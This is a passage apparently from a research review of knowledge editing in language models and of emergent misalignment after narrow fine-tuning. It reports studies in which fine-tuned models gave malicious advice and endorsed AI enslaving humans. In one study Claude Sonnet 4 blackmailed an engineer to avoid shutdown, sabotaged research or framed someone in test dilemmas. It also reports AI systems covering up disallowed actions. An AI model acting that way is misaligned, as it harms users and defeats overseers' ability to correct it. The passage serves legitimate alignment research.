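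These correlations may be higher than a user would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects. Most randomly chosen pairs might have similarly small effects, which are harder to rank. CLaRE also predicts only the size of a change, so a high score could mean that the model will correctly place the tower in Italy or that it will wrongly place the Louvre in Rome. CLaRE is most useful for choosing which facts to check after an edit, or to protect during one.

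### Where the model stores a fact and where to edit it

ROME's design assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, edited the fact at several layers, and compared the results. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

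Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME has a success score of at least 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. They also tried four editing methods and four further tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

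Meng and colleagues had reported that edits worked best in the same middle layers that tracing identified. Both findings can be true, since their result was an average over many facts. The middle layers are a good choice on average, but tracing an individual fact to layer 3 or layer 18 is not a reason to edit it there.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute. An edit that makes the model output "Rome" might therefore override the mechanism that produced "Paris" but leave it in place, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found after fine-tuning. So a successful edit is weak evidence about which mechanism stored the fact.

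Later studies mostly agree with Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed their result in more models, and chooses layers by their gradients instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between a layer's tracing effect and how well editing that layer worked was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in another. These figures compare layers rather than individual facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues.

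The location of a fact also changes with the wording of the prompt and with further training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. *Moir* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the average peak from layer 8 to layer 14. More complex knowledge may not have a single location. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the formula and the verbal description of a rule traced to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, while examples of the rule traced to layers 13 to 15, so editing the rule in only one place would probably leave the model inconsistent.

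### What happens when edits accumulate

A small side effect may be tolerable after one edit, but people who maintain a model will want to edit it repeatedly. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested repeated editing with changes to Python functions, such as renaming `tuple` to `create_tuple` or swapping the order of a function's arguments. They applied seven editing methods to three code models, then gave the models tasks that involved only unmodified functions. The table shows the share of these tasks for which at least one of five attempts passed every test, with the range across the three models. For the unedited models, this share is 1.00.

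| Method | After one edit | After successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.83–0.93 | 0.81–0.95 |
| A-GRACE | 0.82–0.94 | 0.00–0.95 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 0.80–0.92 | 0.33–0.40 |
| MALMEN | 0.61–0.68 | 0.00 |
| PMET | 0.37–0.91 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.36–0.75 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.28–0.81 | 0.00 |

Even a single ROME edit did far more damage here than we would expect from CounterFact results. A program requires many correct tokens in a row, so slight changes in probability can break it even when they are too small to reverse a choice between "Paris" and "Rome". After successive edits, some models produced only fragments. PMET, another relative of ROME, made one model repeat "def" endlessly. Python can read an unbroken run such as "defdefdef" as a valid name, so at least one of the five attempts at each task compiled, but none passed the tests.

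GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone and stores its edits in a separate memory, was the only method that stayed stable in all three models. It had good locality but often failed to teach the model the change. On tasks where the unedited CodeLlama would have used the changed function, the model edited with GRACE passed 41 per cent, but it used the new version of the function in only 13 per cent and worked around it in the rest. When Chhetri and colleagues used tasks that could not be solved without the new version, no method passed more than 20 per cent. An edit that does nothing would have perfect locality, so a locality score means little without a test that the model has learned the change.

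Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced ROME's sudden collapses to irregularities in its code, and their corrected version no longer collapsed in long sequences of edits. These irregularities may explain some of ROME's zero scores in other studies, but they are less likely to explain why MALMEN, which works quite differently, also failed.

Measuring an edit's side effects properly takes several kinds of test. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edited models to stop them from reproducing certain passages. One neuron can serve several features, so they changed what selected neurons write to the residual stream instead of switching them off. They then checked for side effects on other passages that need the same words, on random text and on general benchmarks, and repeated the benchmarks as the number of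 edits grew to 100.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) changes the training objective to reduce accumulated side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps rewarding the model for making "Rome" more likely, even when it is already the obvious answer, and places no limit on how the probabilities of other words change. KLOD stops rewarding the new answer once its probability reaches 85 per cent. It also penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of all the other words and in the predictions for the words of the prompt.

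Jeong and colleagues tested locality by using KLOD to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, training on them together in shuffled batches. They measured locality as the percentage of the model's earlier answers that stayed the same after the edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| LocFT-BF (fine-tuning) | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
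| OVERTONE (fine-tuning) | 99.8 | 58.1 | 1.8 |
| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

KLOD preserved far more answers about unrelated facts than the other methods did, but more than half still changed. Its edits also carried over to fewer rewordings than those of the two closest alternatives, although in Qwen2.5-7B it did better than both on rewordings and on unrelated facts.

The penalty on other words can also discourage changes that should follow from an edit. Suppose that, after "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent and "Rome" and "Italy" 1 per cent each. If an edit raises "Rome" to 85 per cent and keeps the proportions among the other words the same, "Paris" falls to about 14 per cent and "Italy" to 0.15 per cent. "Italy" is now a correct answer, but the objective penalises any increase in its share of the probability left for words other than "Rome".

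## Testing whether narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Ordinary fine-tuning, unlike editing a single fact, doesn't specify in advance what should change. Researchers therefore test whether its effects on behaviour stayed local by asking the model about subjects far from the training data and comparing its answers with those of a control. In the best-known test of this kind, a model trained to write flawed code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

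### The insecure code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. When they asked the model about other subjects, its answers sometimes included malicious advice, deception or statements that AI should enslave humans.

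On eight open-ended questions, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, but Betley and colleagues had picked these questions after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The lower figure is the better estimate of how broadly the training changed behaviour, because those questions weren't chosen for their answers. Rates also differ between models, and the highest they observed was about 50 per cent.

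Two control models trained on similar data did not become broadly misaligned. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the users in its examples asked for the code as teaching material, for instance for a computer security class.

The teaching control is the more informative of the two. Its examples are as narrow in subject as the original ones and contain the same code, so insecure code alone can't explain the spread. The two sets differ in what they imply about the assistant. In the control, it helps a teacher who asked for a flawed program, but in the original examples it betrays a stranger by slipping the same flaw into their project. The experiment therefore refutes the simple prediction that training on a narrow subject changes behaviour only locally. It doesn't refute the more careful prediction about sparse shifts,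 because training on a narrow subject doesn't necessarily involve a sparse shift.

### What a fair test requires

Later studies have disagreed about how common emergent misalignment is, partly because they measured it differently. A fair test has five parts:

1. Train a control on the same prompts with harmless responses and the same settings. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety too. Rim and colleagues, whom Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite, found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in one class of models.
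2. Repeat both kinds of training with several random seeds. Sampling more answers from one trained model gives a better estimate for that model, but not for the next training run.
3. Fix the questions before seeing any answers, and drop those that overlap with the training subject. A request for malware is a poor test of whether training on insecure code has spread, because malware is also code.
4. Set the scoring rules in advance. Usually another language model acts as judge and scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Many studies follow Betley and colleagues in counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.
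5. Measure capability and refusals separately. A model that has forgotten facts can look deceptive, and one that refuses every request can look safe.

The coherence threshold is necessary because a fine-tuned model sometimes answers an ordinary question with nonsense or a block of Python, but it also changes the denominator of the misalignment rate. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are incoherent and 42 of the rest are misaligned. The rate is 6 per cent of the coherent answers but 4.2 per cent of all answers, so a study should report how many answers it discarded. The choice of judge also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 answers, their agreement was only moderate (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

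### Replications across models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the same effect, but smaller. On the eight original questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a control trained on secure code. The original figure was 20 per cent, and some of the difference may be due to the use of a different judge. The effect depended heavily on the question. When asked for its wish, the insecure-code model had an average alignment score of 65.9, against 98.0 for the control. When a user complained about a husband, the scores were 91.4 and 93.5.

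The researchers then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on a new set of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

Each model was trained separately on both kinds of code, nearly always with two random seeds. The table shows the five models with a statistically significant drop in alignment on at least one seed. Alignment is scored from 0 to 10, and the drop is the control's average score minus that of the model trained on insecure code. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

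| Model | Weights | Drop, first seed | Drop, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only 2 of the 12 models were consistently misaligned, but that count is sensitive to the significance cut-off. Llama-3.1-70B missed the 0.05 cut-off on one seed, with a p-value of 0.051. A more accurate summary would be that the effect was clear in two models, uncertain in three and undetected in seven. The effect is still much less common than the GPT-4o results would suggest, and the differences between seeds of the same model show why a single run is not enough.

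Larger models tended to have larger drops, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 models and GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this correlation may be due to a few very large models. They found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights, but that is unlikely to be a general threshold, because Betley and colleagues saw misalignment in a Qwen model with 32 billion.

The training data matter as well as the size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them scored lower for alignment, and size predicted the drop (a correlation of 0.90) even better than it had for code. Some of the decline may be the intended effect of the training, since the sentences are about human safety and the data taught the models to disregard it. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, is less closely related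 to reckless medical advice, and 7 of the 12 models became less truthful on it.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested saved checkpoints to see when the misalignment began. In each of the seven runs with a significant drop, they found the last checkpoint at which the model didn't differ significantly from its control. By then the models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average, measured by how insecure their code was. The figure was above 90 per cent in five runs, and 75 and 87 per cent in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 training steps.

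This order is a little surprising. In the formula for a single gradient step, the side effect is proportional to the remaining error on the training example, so further training should cause few new side effects once the model has learned the examples. But a score for insecure code can reach its maximum while the model is still learning to reproduce the examples' exact wording. Later steps would then still have gradients, which could change the model's behaviour on other subjects without making it much better at writing insecure code.

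Early stopping takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals, but it has limits. A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small difference, which could easily go unnoticed with 720 answers per model. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so stopping early may have hidden the misalignment in that model instead of preventing it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, deteriorating about as much as its control.

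Early stopping also depends on testing for the right misbehaviour. It prevented a loss of truthfulness in 11 of 13 affected runs. In one of the other two, the loss appeared when the model had learned only 6 per cent of the task, and in the other, before it had measurably learned any. With the medical data, alignment scores fell when the models had learned an average of 39 per cent of the task, and no model could keep 90 per cent of the skill without the misalignment. A firm could use early stopping to teach a model an unusual coding style, but probably not to make it reckless towards patients and careful with everyone else.

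OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so for that model Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the difference in alignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill. They tried only one reduced rate, and another might do better.

### Separating eight kinds of misbehaviour

A single misalignment rate may not show which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduce EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that measures eight behaviours separately: hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each fine-tuned model, they removed the items that matched the subject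 of its training.

If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the benchmark records

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the possible increase that took place. A rise from 10 to 28 per cent gives 0.2, and so does a rise from 60 to 68 per cent. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that were likely to cause misalignment. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts and harmless responses, and the controls showed almost no shift. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, with the last two columns in percentage points.

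| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Coherent answers | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
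| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Gemma-4-31B barely changed on average, but its shift in deception is close to that of Llama-3.3-70B. Deception was common in these models from the start, at 46 to 70 per cent, so a large Δ can correspond to a modest rise in the rate itself. Ministral-3-14B has the largest overall shift but also lost the most capability, which may explain part of that shift. Qwen3-8B showed a fair amount of misalignment but gave far fewer coherent answers, so its results come from a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample.

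Domingues and colleagues also put the original eight questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The misalignment rate on these questions correlated strongly with the overall size of the shift (rank correlation 0.84) but poorly predicted which behaviours shifted. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A researcher who relied on the eight questions would have wrongly concluded that the update's effect on behaviour was local.

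Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. Despite the apparent conflict, this and Schreiber and Goldstein's findings can both be true, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion weights, well below the range where Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects. The rate of 0.00 for insecure code also agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models. Domingues and colleagues used one seed and one learning rate throughout. A lower learning rate reduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, so some differences between models may reflect how well the chosen rate suited each one.

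Qwen3.8-27B is the most interesting exception. Its behaviour stayed the same, and the researchers suspect its architecture is the reason, because their LoRA adapters changed how tokens exchange information in only 16 of its 64 layers. If they are right, changing this in the other 48 layers as well should produce the misalignment.

### Realignment and lost refusals

Some earlier work reported that a few good examples could reverse emergent misalignment, which would suggest that the change was shallow. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round made the model broadly misaligned. In the second round, about 40 good examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist the third round of training.

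However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the third round made the model misaligned again. They conclude that evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers claimed. This is a strong reason to distrust claims of quick recovery, at least from data with unmatched lengths, but weaker evidence against the original effect, which they reproduced. Length also can't explain the difference between Betley and colleagues' main model and the teaching control, because both learned from the same code.

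Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of compliance with harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein got a similar result with GPT-4o, which refused 98.1 per cent of such requests after training on insecure code and 99.0 per cent after training on secure code. Emergent misalignment mostly appears as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a developer who checked only whether the model still refused harmful requests could easily miss it.

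In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-weight models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. The models also refused less often in unrelated areas, such as bias, and the effect spread more widely after the safety training. Adding a small amount of data from the affected areas largely restored refusals there, while refusals in the target area stayed lower. The researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, but it differs from the side effect Betley and colleagues found. It may also be less surprising, because safety is a broad concept that overlaps with many of the other areas.

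### Alignment training that spreads too little

Developers often have the opposite problem, where training a model to behave well improves its behaviour only in situations like the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 per cent of trials in a set of fictional dilemmas, where it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

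To correct the behaviour, the researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it faced dilemmas much like those in the test and did nothing wrong. They then tried the same dilemmas with better-reasoned responses, which the model wrote with extra instructions about ethics. They deleted these instructions before training. Finally, they tried data in which the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

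| Training data | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, misbehaviour filtered out (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, better-reasoned responses (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same, with more data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

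Training on dilemmas like those in the test could eventually bring the test score close to zero, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations, so a low score no longer indicated that the model behaved well elsewhere. Training on the advice data achieved the same score with about 1/28 as many tokens, and the model did better in the audits.

The zero-gradient result from earlier partly explains why the first dataset had so little effect, even on the test it resembled. Training a model on its own unfiltered samples produces no change on average. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78 per cent of trials, so removing the bad transcripts left responses close to what it would have written anyway. The extra instructions produced responses that differed more from its usual ones, so training on them could change the model more. The zero-gradient result does not explain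 why the later gains failed to carry over to the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues think training on the advice data had a broader effect because the model learned the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning reasons. The advice data also differed in format and subject, and the model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how its models should behave. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, so unfamiliar subject matter was not enough by itself to produce the broader effect.

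Renaming the AI in one of the dilemmas gave another sign of narrow learning. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story called the AI something other than Claude. The effect of its safety training seems to have depended partly on the character being called Claude, although misbehaviour was fairly common under either name.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment. Lindsey added that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Those incidents show that alignment training still leaves gaps, but they could have happened for reasons other than the training's effects spreading too little.

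Training against specific failures can have broader effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten specific failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged methods that exploited quirks of a single test.

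### When narrow training stays narrow

The behavioural effects of training on one subject seem most likely to stay local when the examples have an innocent explanation, as in the teaching control. Stopping soon after the model has learned the task also helps, as does including data from other areas where behaviour should stay the same. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, smaller models were less affected, although reckless medical advice lowered the alignment scores of every model. None of these conditions guarantees that the effects stay local, and most of the evidence comes from data that researchers chose because they expected trouble. Training on a few thousand competent legal letters would probably have milder effects, but these experiments didn't test such data.

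Good behaviour may appear to spread less than bad behaviour partly because of which situations researchers test. A well-behaved model already answers most ordinary questions properly, so bad training can make many of those answers worse, but good training can show an improvement only where the model still fails. In the model Kutasov and colleagues studied, those failures occurred when it acted through software tools, and its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations.

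Developers need alignment training to generalise because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though this material didn't mention their tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe related work at OpenAI, where reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved results on several alignment benchmarks. They reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects on others, perhaps because their training data were not good enough to improve newer models.

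Whether a broad change counts as a side effect therefore depends on what the training was for. If the firm trains its model to admit uncertainty about legal precedents, it will probably want the model to admit uncertainty about tax rules too, but not to write emails in the style of a contract.

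## Deciding whether one shared mechanism or many overlaps cause the spread

There are two kinds of explanation for why a model trained on insecure code starts giving dangerous medical advice. Training may have shifted a single mechanism that the model uses on every subject, such as its representation of who is speaking. That shift would be sparse, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts, even though its effects are broad. Or training may have disturbed many features that overlap with the ones for insecure code, which would contradict the hypothesis because the shift would not be sparse.

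### How a sparse shift can have broad effects

This example uses invented figures for a model of text by two kinds of author. Careful authors make up 99 per cent of authors, and 2 per cent of their programs have a security hole. The other 1 per cent are malicious, and 60 per cent of their programs have one. Malicious authors also give harmful answers to 50 per cent of medical questions, compared with 0.1 per cent for careful authors. The table gives the probabilities for an author after the model has been given some of that author's programs.

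| Programs read so far | Author is malicious | Next medical answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.6% |
| One insecure program | 23% | 12% |
| Two insecure programs | 90% | 45% |
| Two insecure programs that a teacher asked for | 1% | 0.6% |

Only the probability of each kind of author changes from row to row. The rules that link authors to programs and to medical answers stay the same, just as the law of cooling did in Austria and Switzerland. The last row rests on the assumption that careful and malicious authors are equally likely to write a flawed program when a teacher requests one, so the program is no evidence of which kind of author wrote it. This would explain why the control model that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed programs requested for teaching did not become broadly misaligned.

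Gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but it could have a similar effect if the model already has a malicious-speaker feature that many circuits use as input. Strengthening this feature would make insecure code more likely and so reduce the training loss. Any harmful effect on medical answers would not raise the loss, because the training data contain no medical questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that general misalignment achieves a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations than narrow misalignment, which might explain why training would strengthen a shared feature. A model can still learn to misbehave narrowly if training includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

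### How overlapping features spread a change

The other explanation starts from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and so can't make all their directions perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input.

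To see how strengthening one feature affects its neighbours, write the activation vector as a sum of features,

h = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ,

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, with length 1, and aⱼ is its strength. A later layer that reads feature i along its direction gets

fᵢ · h = aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(fᵢ · fⱼ).

The sum on the right is the interference. If fine-tuning strengthens feature k by Δ, the reading for feature i changes by

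Δ(fᵢ · fₖ),

which is Δ times the cosine of the angle between the two features. Suppose that training strengthens "insecure code" by 10. A feature for contempt towards the user, at a cosine of 0.3, then reads 3 higher, while a feature for French, at a cosine of 0.01, reads 0.1 higher. If the next layer ignores readings below 1, contempt switches on and French stays off.

Crowding sets a minimum for the total overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use the Welch bound, a known result which implies that, for d features in m dimensions, an average feature's squared cosines with all the others add up to at least d/m − 1. With 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 31, so the squared changes in the other features' readings add up to at least 31Δ² on average. If spread evenly, the changes are only about 0.015Δ per feature, or 0.15 in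 the example, which is below the threshold. Crowding alone therefore causes small changes across many features, while large side effects require other features whose directions are close to that of the changed feature.

Miller and colleagues also tested what happens when features overlap less. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B around a sparse autoencoder, with a penalty that kept its feature directions nearly perpendicular. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" in a maths problem with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer. Stronger penalties made such replacements more isolated without significantly reducing the model's accuracy on school maths. This supports the claim that overlap causes spill-over when a researcher changes one feature by hand, but the effects of fine-tuning may spread differently.

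The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | One shared mechanism | Many overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the change in the suspected mechanism | Most of the broad change disappears | Most of it remains |
| Train on different kinds of harmful data | The same mechanism shifts each time | Different features shift, depending on the data |
| Ask about increasingly distant subjects | The effect persists wherever the model uses the mechanism | The effect fades as the features overlap less |
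| Divide the same amount of harmful data among more subjects | Stronger evidence about the speaker, so more misalignment | Weaker pressure on each set of features, so less misalignment |

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a shared mechanism in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every dataset caused broad misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They then steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 features that had grown stronger and kept the ten with the greatest effect. Adding these features to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the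 fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

The most powerful feature, "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts to play a character without rules. Among the models examined, the change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Of the other nine features, several represent sarcasm or satire, and one represents understatement. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to strengthen the sarcasm features, while subtly wrong advice tended to strengthen the understatement feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. These results suggest that there is a small family of features for character and tone, and that the training data determines which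 ones grow stronger.

One of the team's repairs gives better evidence that the broad change is separate from the narrow one. They trained a model that insecure code had made misaligned for 35 steps on correct health advice. Only 0.5 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, yet it wrote insecure code more often than a model repaired with secure code. Some of the repair's speed may come from differences between the datasets, as Rao and colleagues found in their own experiments, but speed alone wouldn't explain why the broad misalignment largely disappeared while more of the insecure coding habit remained.

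In a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) noted that the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimated how much each feature contributed to misaligned answers compared with aligned answers to the same prompts. They studied one model trained on wrong health information and another that sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same "provocative" feature, which responds to heated political writing, ranked first in both models. It was also the most effective for steering, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and inappropriate agreement by 40 per cent. Many other features could steer the models too, so this one has an unusually broad effect but isn't the only one that can produce these behaviours.

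In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning, whether harmful or harmless, changed the average activation of 7 to 27 per cent of features, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. They selected 25 to 39 suspicious features in each model and found 4 to 9 that could cause misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never caused misalignment.

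The number of changed features can't show whether one shared mechanism or many overlaps cause the spread. Even 7 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000 features is about 9,000, but a single change in how an early layer represents the speaker can change thousands of features in later layers. The size of each change can't distinguish the two explanations either, because it was unrelated to how well a feature steered the model.

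Strengthening a persona feature through training wasn't always enough to produce coherent harmful answers. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web documents that strongly activated the features they had identified, many of them about villains and domination. This strengthened 21 of 23 features, but the models often produced text that resembled web pages instead. Training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from such documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8 per cent. The features may need to be linked to the assistant's role as well as strengthened.

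### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The researchers in these studies chose features by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) instead extracted the suspected mechanism from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model generate a response, then ran the model on that response twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the residual stream came from the description. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects.

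The persona subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120), because the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. That baseline is easy to exceed, and subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.801). But the shared persona subspace overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.182, so it mostly represents something other than style.

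Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. In other experiments, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model while it generated text, or removed the subspace from the weight gradients so that the trained matrices could not change along it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
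| Add to the original model | Up to 45.4% | None with a random vector |
| Remove from weight gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

The results for activations show that the subspace can cause misalignment and that this model didn't become misaligned without it. They are weaker evidence about why misalignment spreads, because removing the subspace also kept the model from learning the harmful advice, and its score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. A model that can't learn to give bad medical advice is unlikely to give bad advice on other subjects. Nadaf points out that both measures depend on the same alignment scores, and that giving reckless advice may itself be part of the persona. The random subspace is also an imperfect control because it may carry much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace.

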